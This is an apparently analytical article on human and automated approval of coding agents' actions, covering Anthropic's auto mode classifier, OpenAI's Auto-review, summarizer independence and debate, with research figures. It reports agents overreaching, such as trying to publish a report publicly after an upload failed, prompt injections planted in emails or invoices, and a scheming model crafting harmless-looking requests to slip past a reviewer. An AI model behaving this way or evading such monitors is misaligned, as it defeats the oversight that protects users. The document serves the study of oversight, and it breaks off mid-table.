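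Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, but 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

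By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off all permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Others always allow commands beginning with `python`, which in practice allows almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that users had approved actions automatically in 80 of them. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt had shown a command but not its effects.

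Rejecting more plans would not stop reviewers from approving bad commands. A plan is only what the agent says it will do, and approving it does not limit the commands the agent can issue. An agent can present a sensible plan for tidying a project and then issue a command that deletes the wrong folder.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode leaves most decisions to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process as it worked in March 2026:

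1. Before the agent reads a web page, a file or the output of a command, a separate check scans it for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning to what the agent reads.
2. The agent issues a tool call. Fixed rules allow calls that only read or search, and also edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later.
3. Other calls, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. The software first removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of its tool calls and the results the tools returned. The user's messages and the tool calls themselves remain.
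4. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
5. If it says "block", it considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
6. When it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

Users can add their own rules for what the classifier should block or trust. Auto mode suspends rules such as "always allow `python`", because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

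The two rounds in steps 4 and 5 trade safety against interruptions:

| Test | After the quick answer | After both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 from Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second round can only overturn a block, so it allows many harmless calls that would otherwise have stayed blocked, along with a few dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted this risk because blocking one harmless call in twelve would have made long sessions very tedious.

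### Withholding the agent's prose

The classifier never receives the description that a person sees in the permission prompt, such as "Run the test suite". Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the tool results to keep prompt injections away from the classifier.

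An agent's explanation may matter little to a reviewer judging its action. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. The agent could have given a reasonable-sounding explanation, such as needing a temporary place for the file. A reviewer who sees only the request and the command can still tell that the user never asked for the report to be public.

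When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the cases of overreach. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to judge and leaves less room for the agent's own framing. With the tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Anthropic published only the direction of these effects. Because it added the messages and the tool results together, the test can't show how much harm the messages do by themselves. The models that Kodathala and colleagues tested had a trusted card to check against, and removing the agent's explanation hardly changed their decisions.

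This protection also deprives the classifier of context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. If the agent asks a question in its prose and the user replies only "yes", the classifier would presumably receive the answer without the question.

The loss is more serious when the danger is inside a file. The classifier can examine a script that the agent has just written, because writing it was a tool call, but it cannot examine a script that was already in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, which may be temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.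 Even an accurate permission prompt would be identical in both cases.

Caper runs each command first in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that it can restore afterwards. Software records which files changed and what the command tried to send, and a model uses this record to decide whether to keep the result. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks that hid a harmful action inside a tool, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. Without the record, the model had to guess at the command's effects and blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the record, it blocked 1.0%, and harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks. With Anthropic's auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, but the researchers had replaced its usual classifier model with one from OpenAI, so the figure is better evidence about the design than about the product.

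Trusted software can therefore give an approver the missing context without the approver having to read the agent's account. Anthropic's classifier, for example, now receives the project's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public or private before an upload of code.

### Why the 17% and the 89% can't be compared

The classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the tester study and missed 11%, compared with 17% in March. The lower figure does not necessarily show an improvement, because the two figures measure different abilities. The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous, so the classifier mainly had to recognise the danger. The 52 earlier cases came from real sessions in which an agent was trying to help and went too far, so the classifier also had to decide whether the user had authorised the action.

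In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might overwrite the shared history of the code to do it. The request doesn't cover the overwriting. A person who read only the agent's command could make the same mistake.

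The 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it is based on only about nine misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so the set can't be used to compare people with the classifier.

Ambiguous requests are harder still. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope, such as how much to delete. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Part of the reason is that edits to project files skip the classifier (step 2 above), and these made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. When the expected cleanup command was unavailable, agents often edited a file directly to get the same effect. But even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of those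 that exceeded the user's authority, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers chose these requests to be difficult, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since, so the 81.0% is not an estimate of everyday risk, but it does show how much the result depends on which cases a test includes.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that by default blocks network access and prevents changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Codex needs approval only to go beyond those limits, and in Auto-review a second agent gives or refuses it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works at OpenAI with 10,000 actions. The sandbox allows 9,280 of them, and the other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. After the seven refusals, Codex finds a safer way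 in four cases and stops to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

OpenAI's reviewer receives much more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, it gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself without changing anything, though it rarely does.

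| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's visible prose | Withheld | Included |
| Tool results | Withheld | Included where relevant |
| Harmless actions | 0.4% of staff's tool calls blocked | 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox approved |
| Overreach | 83% of 52 real cases caught | 90.3% of invented cases caught |

A reviewer that sees tool results can check where a job number came from, but those results could also carry an attacker's instructions or a persuasive excuse. OpenAI found cases in which its reviewer could be misled into approving commands. It hasn't published a comparison of its reviewer with and without the agent's prose, and the rates in the table can't show which design is better because each company used its own cases.

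OpenAI measured the 99.1% approval rate on requests that its staff had approved, and treated their approval as showing that an action was acceptable. If people click through prompts, some of those approvals were mistakes, and an automatic reviewer that repeated them would be scored as correct. This reviewer's approval rate is higher than the 97% for Claude Code's users, yet it catches most invented cases of overreach, so a high approval rate alone shows very little about how well a person or an automatic reviewer is reviewing.

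Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test its auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review against 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference comes from the agents rather than the reviewers. With no reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

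Neither Anthropic's classifier nor Auto-review is designed mainly to stop an agent that deliberately works against its user. Anthropic tunes its classifier to catch overreach and honest mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a scheming model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

### How far to trust the tester study

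The testers were not risking anything of their own, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a tired developer working alone. It is hard to say which effect was stronger. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that professional testers can miss an obvious danger, but a poor estimate of how often developers miss one when working with their own files.

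Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want a good result for auto mode, which lets its agent work for longer without stopping. The company designed the study, provided the classifier and published the outcome along with its decision to make auto mode the default. It did not publish how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the study. The 0.4% figure from staff traffic provides some of this information for the classifier, but it also comes from Anthropic.

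Evidence from real sessions also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an outside firm, attacked the classifier with invented cases. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and some of the gain extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen.

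These results are strong evidence that auto mode is safer than a tired user clicking "approve". The 75-point gap in the tester study is too large for the artificial setting alone to explain. The evidence that auto mode is safer than a careful reviewer is much weaker. Anthropic itself wrote in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

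### Replacing the reviewer or repairing the prompt

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that the main risks with auto mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer". But the average human reviewer is answering today's prompts, and a classifier doesn't make those easier to judge. Salerno and colleagues would rather improve the prompts. They recommend making important actions easier to review, showing whether an action can be undone, and letting users reject an entire approach instead of a single command. They also warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may only be tired.

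Better or fewer prompts might not be enough. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent people only the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the group that saw all 18 actions. A third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They wanted to keep the decision and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but keeping it didn't make them stricter. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions.

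Auto mode still needs human judgement, because the software falls back on a person after repeated blocks. That person has not been reviewing the agent's actions until then and has to decide a case that the classifier and the agent could not resolve. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on) themselves. Its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, presents auto mode as the normal starting point but lists manual approval as best for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

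The tester study gives reason to doubt this advice, which leaves the most dangerous decisions to people, because its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if the person sees only a few prompts, knows that each one matters and understands the system that the command will change. Claude Code allows this arrangement, because a user can write an "ask" rule that makes chosen actions, such as releasing new software to customers, trigger a prompt even in auto mode. The tester study didn't measure how well people do under those conditions, as its testers faced a stream of routine prompts in a workspace that wasn't theirs.

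## Summaries written by a second model

A person who doesn't understand a command gains little from seeing it exactly as it will run. Suppose the firm's agent asks to run a script that rebuilds the supplier database. The script has no payee or amount for an approval card to display, but a second model could read it and write, "This deletes all 212 supplier records and loads 187 new ones, with no backup." The bookkeeper would still decide whether to run the script, whereas in auto mode the classifier decides.

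The second model's description is useful only if it doesn't repeat the agent's mistake or the agent's story.

### Conditions for independence

A second model is an independent summarizer to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. **Its input is the record.** If it shortens the agent's narration instead, a false statement becomes a shorter false statement.
2. **Its instructions come from the reviewer's side.** The firm tells it what to report, such as every recipient and anything that nobody can undo. An agent that wrote the instructions could leave those items out.
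3. **The agent can neither choose it nor address it.** Otherwise the agent could try several summarizers and submit the most favourable result, or explain to the summarizer why the missing backup doesn't matter.
4. **Its errors differ from the agent's.** A second copy of the same model may misread the same line of the script in the same way.

Developers can meet the first two conditions by connecting the software properly. They can meet most of the third by withholding the agent's prose, as Anthropic does with its classifier. But the record still contains text the agent wrote, such as file names and comments in scripts. The fourth depends on the models, so somebody has to measure it.

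### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the agent's narration misleads the bookkeeper in 10% of cases, and so does the summarizer's account. If the errors are unrelated, both accounts mislead in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If they tend to occur together, the chance is higher:

chance that both mislead = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events. If both rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or a 5.5% chance that both errors occur.

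| Correlation | Both accounts mislead | Summarizer misleads when the narration does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.38 | 4.4% | 44% |
| 0.46 | 5.1% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

The last column matters most to the bookkeeper. The summarizer's overall error rate is 10% in every row, but at a correlation of 0.5 it fails in more than half of the cases where the narration is misleading. Exactly one of the two accounts misleads in 18% of cases when the errors are independent and in 9% when the correlation is 0.5, so the bookkeeper sees fewer disagreements and may conclude that the system has become more reliable.

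Two misleading accounts can still contradict each other, which would alert a careful reader. The worst case is that both contain the same false statement.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

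*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Its measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from two models of a given accuracy. The finding is awkward for a firm that wants the best available model both as its agent and as its summarizer.

Newer models have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine companies and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of mostly easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. These are correlations between yes-or-no errors, so they fit the formula and appear in the table above. On the easier mix, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies, so using a different company's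 model would reduce the chance that both accounts mislead only from 5.8% to 5.1%. On the harder test, the two correlations were almost the same. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no detectable difference between same-company and different-company pairs when small models estimated quantities.

Adding more summarizers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes:

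independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine models (k = 9), the result is about 2.2, and adding more similar models would never raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

A second person may be more independent than a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Those correlations concern the size of errors, so they shouldn't be used in the formula above.

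All these studies used questions with known answers, and nobody knows the correlation for descriptions of agent actions. It probably depends on why the narration is false. If the agent misread a script, another model may well misread it too. If the agent read the script correctly but deliberately described it falsely, a summarizer that never receives the narration has no particular reason to produce the same false description, so the correlation could be much lower. But an attacker who has planted text in the record may be able to mislead both models at once, and the correlation could then be higher.

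### Favouring similar models

A summarizer that does read the agent's narration may also judge the agent too favorably. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

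In a test with medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias.

Researchers disagree about whether models favour their own text in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over that of other models in data from earlier experiments, and attributes the apparent self-preference to a liking for model-written text in general. Either explanation supports withholding the agent's narration from the summarizer, because the narration is model-written and is the most obvious text for the summarizer to favour.

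### Finding the decision that matters

A summarizer can meet the first three conditions and still miss the problem. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 code changes to review, all written by agents for Django, a widely used web framework. The models received the original request and the code, and could run tests, but never saw the agents' messages. Fifty-five of the changes were wrong in ways that Django's usual tests did not detect.

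The reviewers accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and correct ones in 288 of 315 (91%). In the best setting, they accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Their true performance may be better, because the researchers had selected faults that were hard to find. For 32 of the 55 faults, the original request also may not have required what the stricter test checked. When the reviewers rejected a wrong change, they usually named the defect, so their explanation would have been useful to a person reading it.

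Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a summarizer for agent actions in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. They took 100 real coding sessions in which the user eventually objected to something the agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. Eight models read each session up to the objection, and each model had to describe the decision the user should check and cite the supporting evidence.

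The models' descriptions scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for how well they matched the decision the user had objected to. The models cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. For three of them, this share fell on average from 67% in the third of sessions with the shortest records to 42% in the third with the longest.

Before giving the record to the models again, the researchers used ordinary software to group each request with the actions and replies that followed it. The three models then found relevant evidence in about 53% of the longest sessions, 11 percentage points more than before. The grouping involved no judgement, so this step couldn't introduce a model's errors.

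These sessions included the agent's replies to the user, so the models did not have a fully independent record. Another part of the study avoided this problem by secretly changing five of a program's behaviours and asking models to compare the program with its documentation. One change made the program score answers by similarity instead of requiring an exact match, and all the existing tests still passed. The models' scores for explaining such changes ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. Two other models graded the explanations, and one was an earlier version of a model in the test, which is not ideal given what is known about favouritism in model grading.

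### When assistance makes people worse

Even a good summarizer will sometimes be wrong, so it matters whether the person notices. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checking assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and the researchers varied how much of this each group saw.

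The study focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was low. The assistant's verdict was right for about 60% of them, while people working alone were right 69% of the time. People who saw the search results and quotations, but not the verdict, were right 73% of the time. Their help raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences where the verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64%, against 62% without help).

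Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right. But when the verdict was wrong, people did significantly worse than those with no help, even though the screen displayed warnings in several places that the assistant could be misleading.

The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, unaided participants' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than they were alone. An assistant could therefore help a new bookkeeper but make an experienced one less accurate.

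The science-article experiment by Irons and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since people accepted the most wrong facts when they saw a model's explanation instead of the source. Both results suggest that a summarizer should present evidence and leave out words like "safe" or "routine".

Software developers already work with model-written critiques every day. CriticGPT, a research model OpenAI introduced in 2024, found faults in code better than individual people did. Jain and colleagues note, however, that people working with it did no better than the model alone. Its successor is a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI by October 2025. At OpenAI, developers changed their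 code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

That figure shows that developers find many of the comments worth acting on, but it doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer misses. OpenAI deliberately accepted more missed faults to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. For approvals of irreversible actions, a firm might well prefer more false alarms and fewer missed faults.

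The reviewer also uses the same underlying model as OpenAI's code-writing agent, which fails the fourth condition. Developers acted on 46% of its comments on code written entirely by the agent and 53% of its comments on human code. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the shared model has not seriously weakened the review. However, a fault that both the agent and the reviewer overlook produces no comment, so it can't affect either rate. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

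There is no direct evidence on how these summaries affect approvals. Sun and colleagues tested summaries of agent decisions without human reviewers, Jain and colleagues tested people on facts instead of actions, and the reviewers who used the Cumulative Consent Ledger saw only correct consequence statements. A direct test would ask people to approve or reject harmful and harmless actions using summaries from a real second model, some of them wrong, and report the approval rate for each kind of action.

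### Text inside the record

A record that the agent can't alter may still contain false statements. If an attacker emails the firm to say that Brandt Paper has changed banks and that the owner has approved the new account, the record will reproduce the email exactly. A summarizer might then write, "The new account has the owner's approval." An attacker could also add a line to the invoice telling any model that reads it to describe the payment as routine.

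The first kind of error can occur without an attacker. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied records that say an action is authorized but mark that claim as unverified. Summarizers dropped the warning entirely in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and models that compress notes for an agent's memory lost it in 36% to 90%.

Hu then tested how much the missing warning affected models deciding whether to approve risky actions that needed proper authorization, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Removing the warning raised approval from 5% to 60% for a small Llama model and from 6% to 99% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some other models approved nearly everything even with the warning.

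In a complete chain, where one model summarized the request, another compressed it and a third decided whether to approve it, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%. A better summarizer kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, but the final model still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Telling the approving models to reject unverified claims worked for some, but others ignored the instruction or also refused legitimate requests.

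Most of these models were small, and all the approvers were models. A human bookkeeper might ask who had authorized the payment, but one who reads only "The new account has the owner's approval" can't tell that the claim came from an email, and has less reason to ask.

### Links, copied values and marked gaps

Three safeguards from the ledger by Hossain and colleagues would also suit a model-written summary. The summary would link to recorded events, copy values from the record, and leave gaps visible.

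Having software copy the values is the most dependable of the three. The summarizer would write a sentence with a blank for the account number, and the software would fill in 9042 from the tool call. The model then couldn't misread the number or replace it with the one the bookkeeper expected. It could still leave out something important, such as a blind copy on an email, so the summary should appear beside the approval card and not replace it. The quotations that helped people in the fact-checking experiment had a similar guarantee, because participants read on the screen that the quoted text came word for word from the web page.

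Software should also find the gaps where it can. Without using a model, it can count that the agent opened 25 of 40 invoices and print that number next to the summary. But a simple count won't show that nobody phoned Brandt Paper about the new account, unless the firm's procedure requires a recorded call and the software checks for it.

Hu similarly recommends that the system store the status of an unverified claim as separate data that stays attached to the claim. The screen could then print "Source: supplier's email, unverified" beside the summary, however the model had worded it. The position of such a label may matter. When Hu added the warning back at the end of a shortened note, approval of risky actions fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but stayed well above its original level.

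Links are the weakest safeguard because they depend on the bookkeeper opening them and on the model choosing the right event. The models in the study by Sun and colleagues often cited none of the relevant evidence. Software can verify that a linked email exists and contains the quoted words, but it can't determine whether a different email would have changed the bookkeeper's mind. Even an authentic email may contain false information, so a link can show that the supplier's email gives a new account, but the claim that the supplier has changed banks needs confirmation from another source.

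## Opposing arguments from two models

A second model that is asked only to describe an action can do so accurately and still give the reviewer no reason to refuse it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so one of them has to look for reasons to refuse the action.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. It works like this:

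1. Two debaters receive a question or a proposed action.
2. Each debater states its answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of argument without comparing everything about the two places.

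The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A lying debater's story has to fit every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues hoped this was true, but experiments would have to test it. They also intended debate for training, after which a model could answer without an opponent. Using it for approvals means holding a debate each time an agent proposes an important action.

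They added that debaters may reveal evidence the judge can't otherwise see, but it must be genuine. This condition matters a great deal for approvals. Two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody uncovers the coin.

Their first experiment met this condition with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that received only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change them. When it didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time, which suggests that an agent should have to commit to its reasons before anyone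 challenges them.

### Consultancy and the approval prompt

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) measures what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is often in the judge's position in a consultancy. An approval prompt written by the agent puts the bookkeeper in the same position. The agent argues for approval, nobody argues for refusal, and the bookkeeper often can't even ask a question.

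The study by Michael and colleagues used human experts, mostly members of a university debating team. The experts had read a science-fiction story, and a judge who had not read it chose between two answers to a hard question about it. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which one expert argued without an opponent. They chose the wrong answer in 16% of debates and in 40% of the consultancies where the expert argued for it. These two error rates are loosely comparable to the rates at which reviewers approve unsafe actions with and without an opposing model, although the judges knew that any expert might be lying.

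Judges also needed fewer rounds in debates (an average of 2.7, compared with 4.0 in consultancies), because the opponent brought up evidence that a dishonest consultant would have hidden. In consultancies, 52% of judges' mistakes happened because they couldn't get the key evidence out of the consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument.

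Debate showed no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, partly because the model quoted little from the story and often repeated itself. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

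### What checked quotations contribute

In both studies, the experts could write whatever they liked, but software marked the quotations that matched the story word for word. These quotations were a small trusted display inside the debate, because the experts could choose which passages to show but couldn't alter them.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of verified quotations, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Some debaters could only argue, some could only quote, and some could do both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, so adding the debaters' arguments to the quotations made it less accurate. The researchers still allowed both in their main experiment because people find quotations alone an unnatural way to follow a dispute. They also warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was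 true.

If the judge can read the evidence directly, debate may add little. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested model judges on nine kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the task relied on an article that was hidden from the judge during debate, judges did best when they could read it themselves. On tasks without a hidden article, such as mathematics, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. A bookkeeper who can compare an account number with the firm's own list should do that before reading any argument about it.

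The same study also tested a version of consultancy in which the consultant chose which answer to argue for. This is closer to an approval prompt, where the agent has chosen the action it describes. The consultant picked the right answer 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but also somewhat more likely to reject right ones.

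### Contested and unfamiliar facts

Later experiments used factual claims that people may already have opinions about instead of stories. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about it, for example that homemade masks filter less well than surgical ones. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

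The consultancies did the most harm when the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of those judges kept their answer. A bookkeeper who doubts a payment and then reads the agent's fluent explanation is in much the same position.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated from their own knowledge, with no hidden text to quote. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and stayed near 50% with consultancy. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%.

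A 16-point improvement is substantial, but these judges still got more than 40% of two-choice questions wrong. The subjects and the judges' starting beliefs differed too much from those in the story experiments to attribute the whole gap in accuracy to quotations. Still, it isn't reasonable to expect 88% accuracy from an approval debate that consists of argument alone.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A firm that wants a model to judge its approval debates would have to test that model first.

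### Trials on code and on agents' instructions

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the most relevant trial for coding agents. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate improved the judging in three of five combinations of models. In those three, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

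The benefit appeared only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had the critic's argument. Elasky and colleagues caution that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

*MADRA* (2025) comes closer to an approval decision. Several models debate whether an instruction to an embodied agent, such as a household robot, is dangerous, and another model checks their reasoning, but no person takes part. None of these experiments asked people to approve or refuse an agent's pending action, so the evidence for using debate in approvals comes from question-answering tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also notes that there is no documented case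 of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

### The 480-euro invoice as a debate

In the invented example, the agent asks to pay Brandt Paper's invoice to the account ending 9042, after an email said the supplier had changed banks. The software holds the tool call and starts a debate on whether the firm should release the payment now.

The agent argues for the payment. The challenger is a different model that works for the reviewer. It can search the firm's records but can't act, and its instructions are to give the strongest reason for refusal, or to agree if it finds none. Each model may write 100 words per turn. To cite evidence, a model points to an entry in the records, and software copies the value and names its source.

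| Point in dispute | Agent's case | Challenger's case |
|---|---|---|
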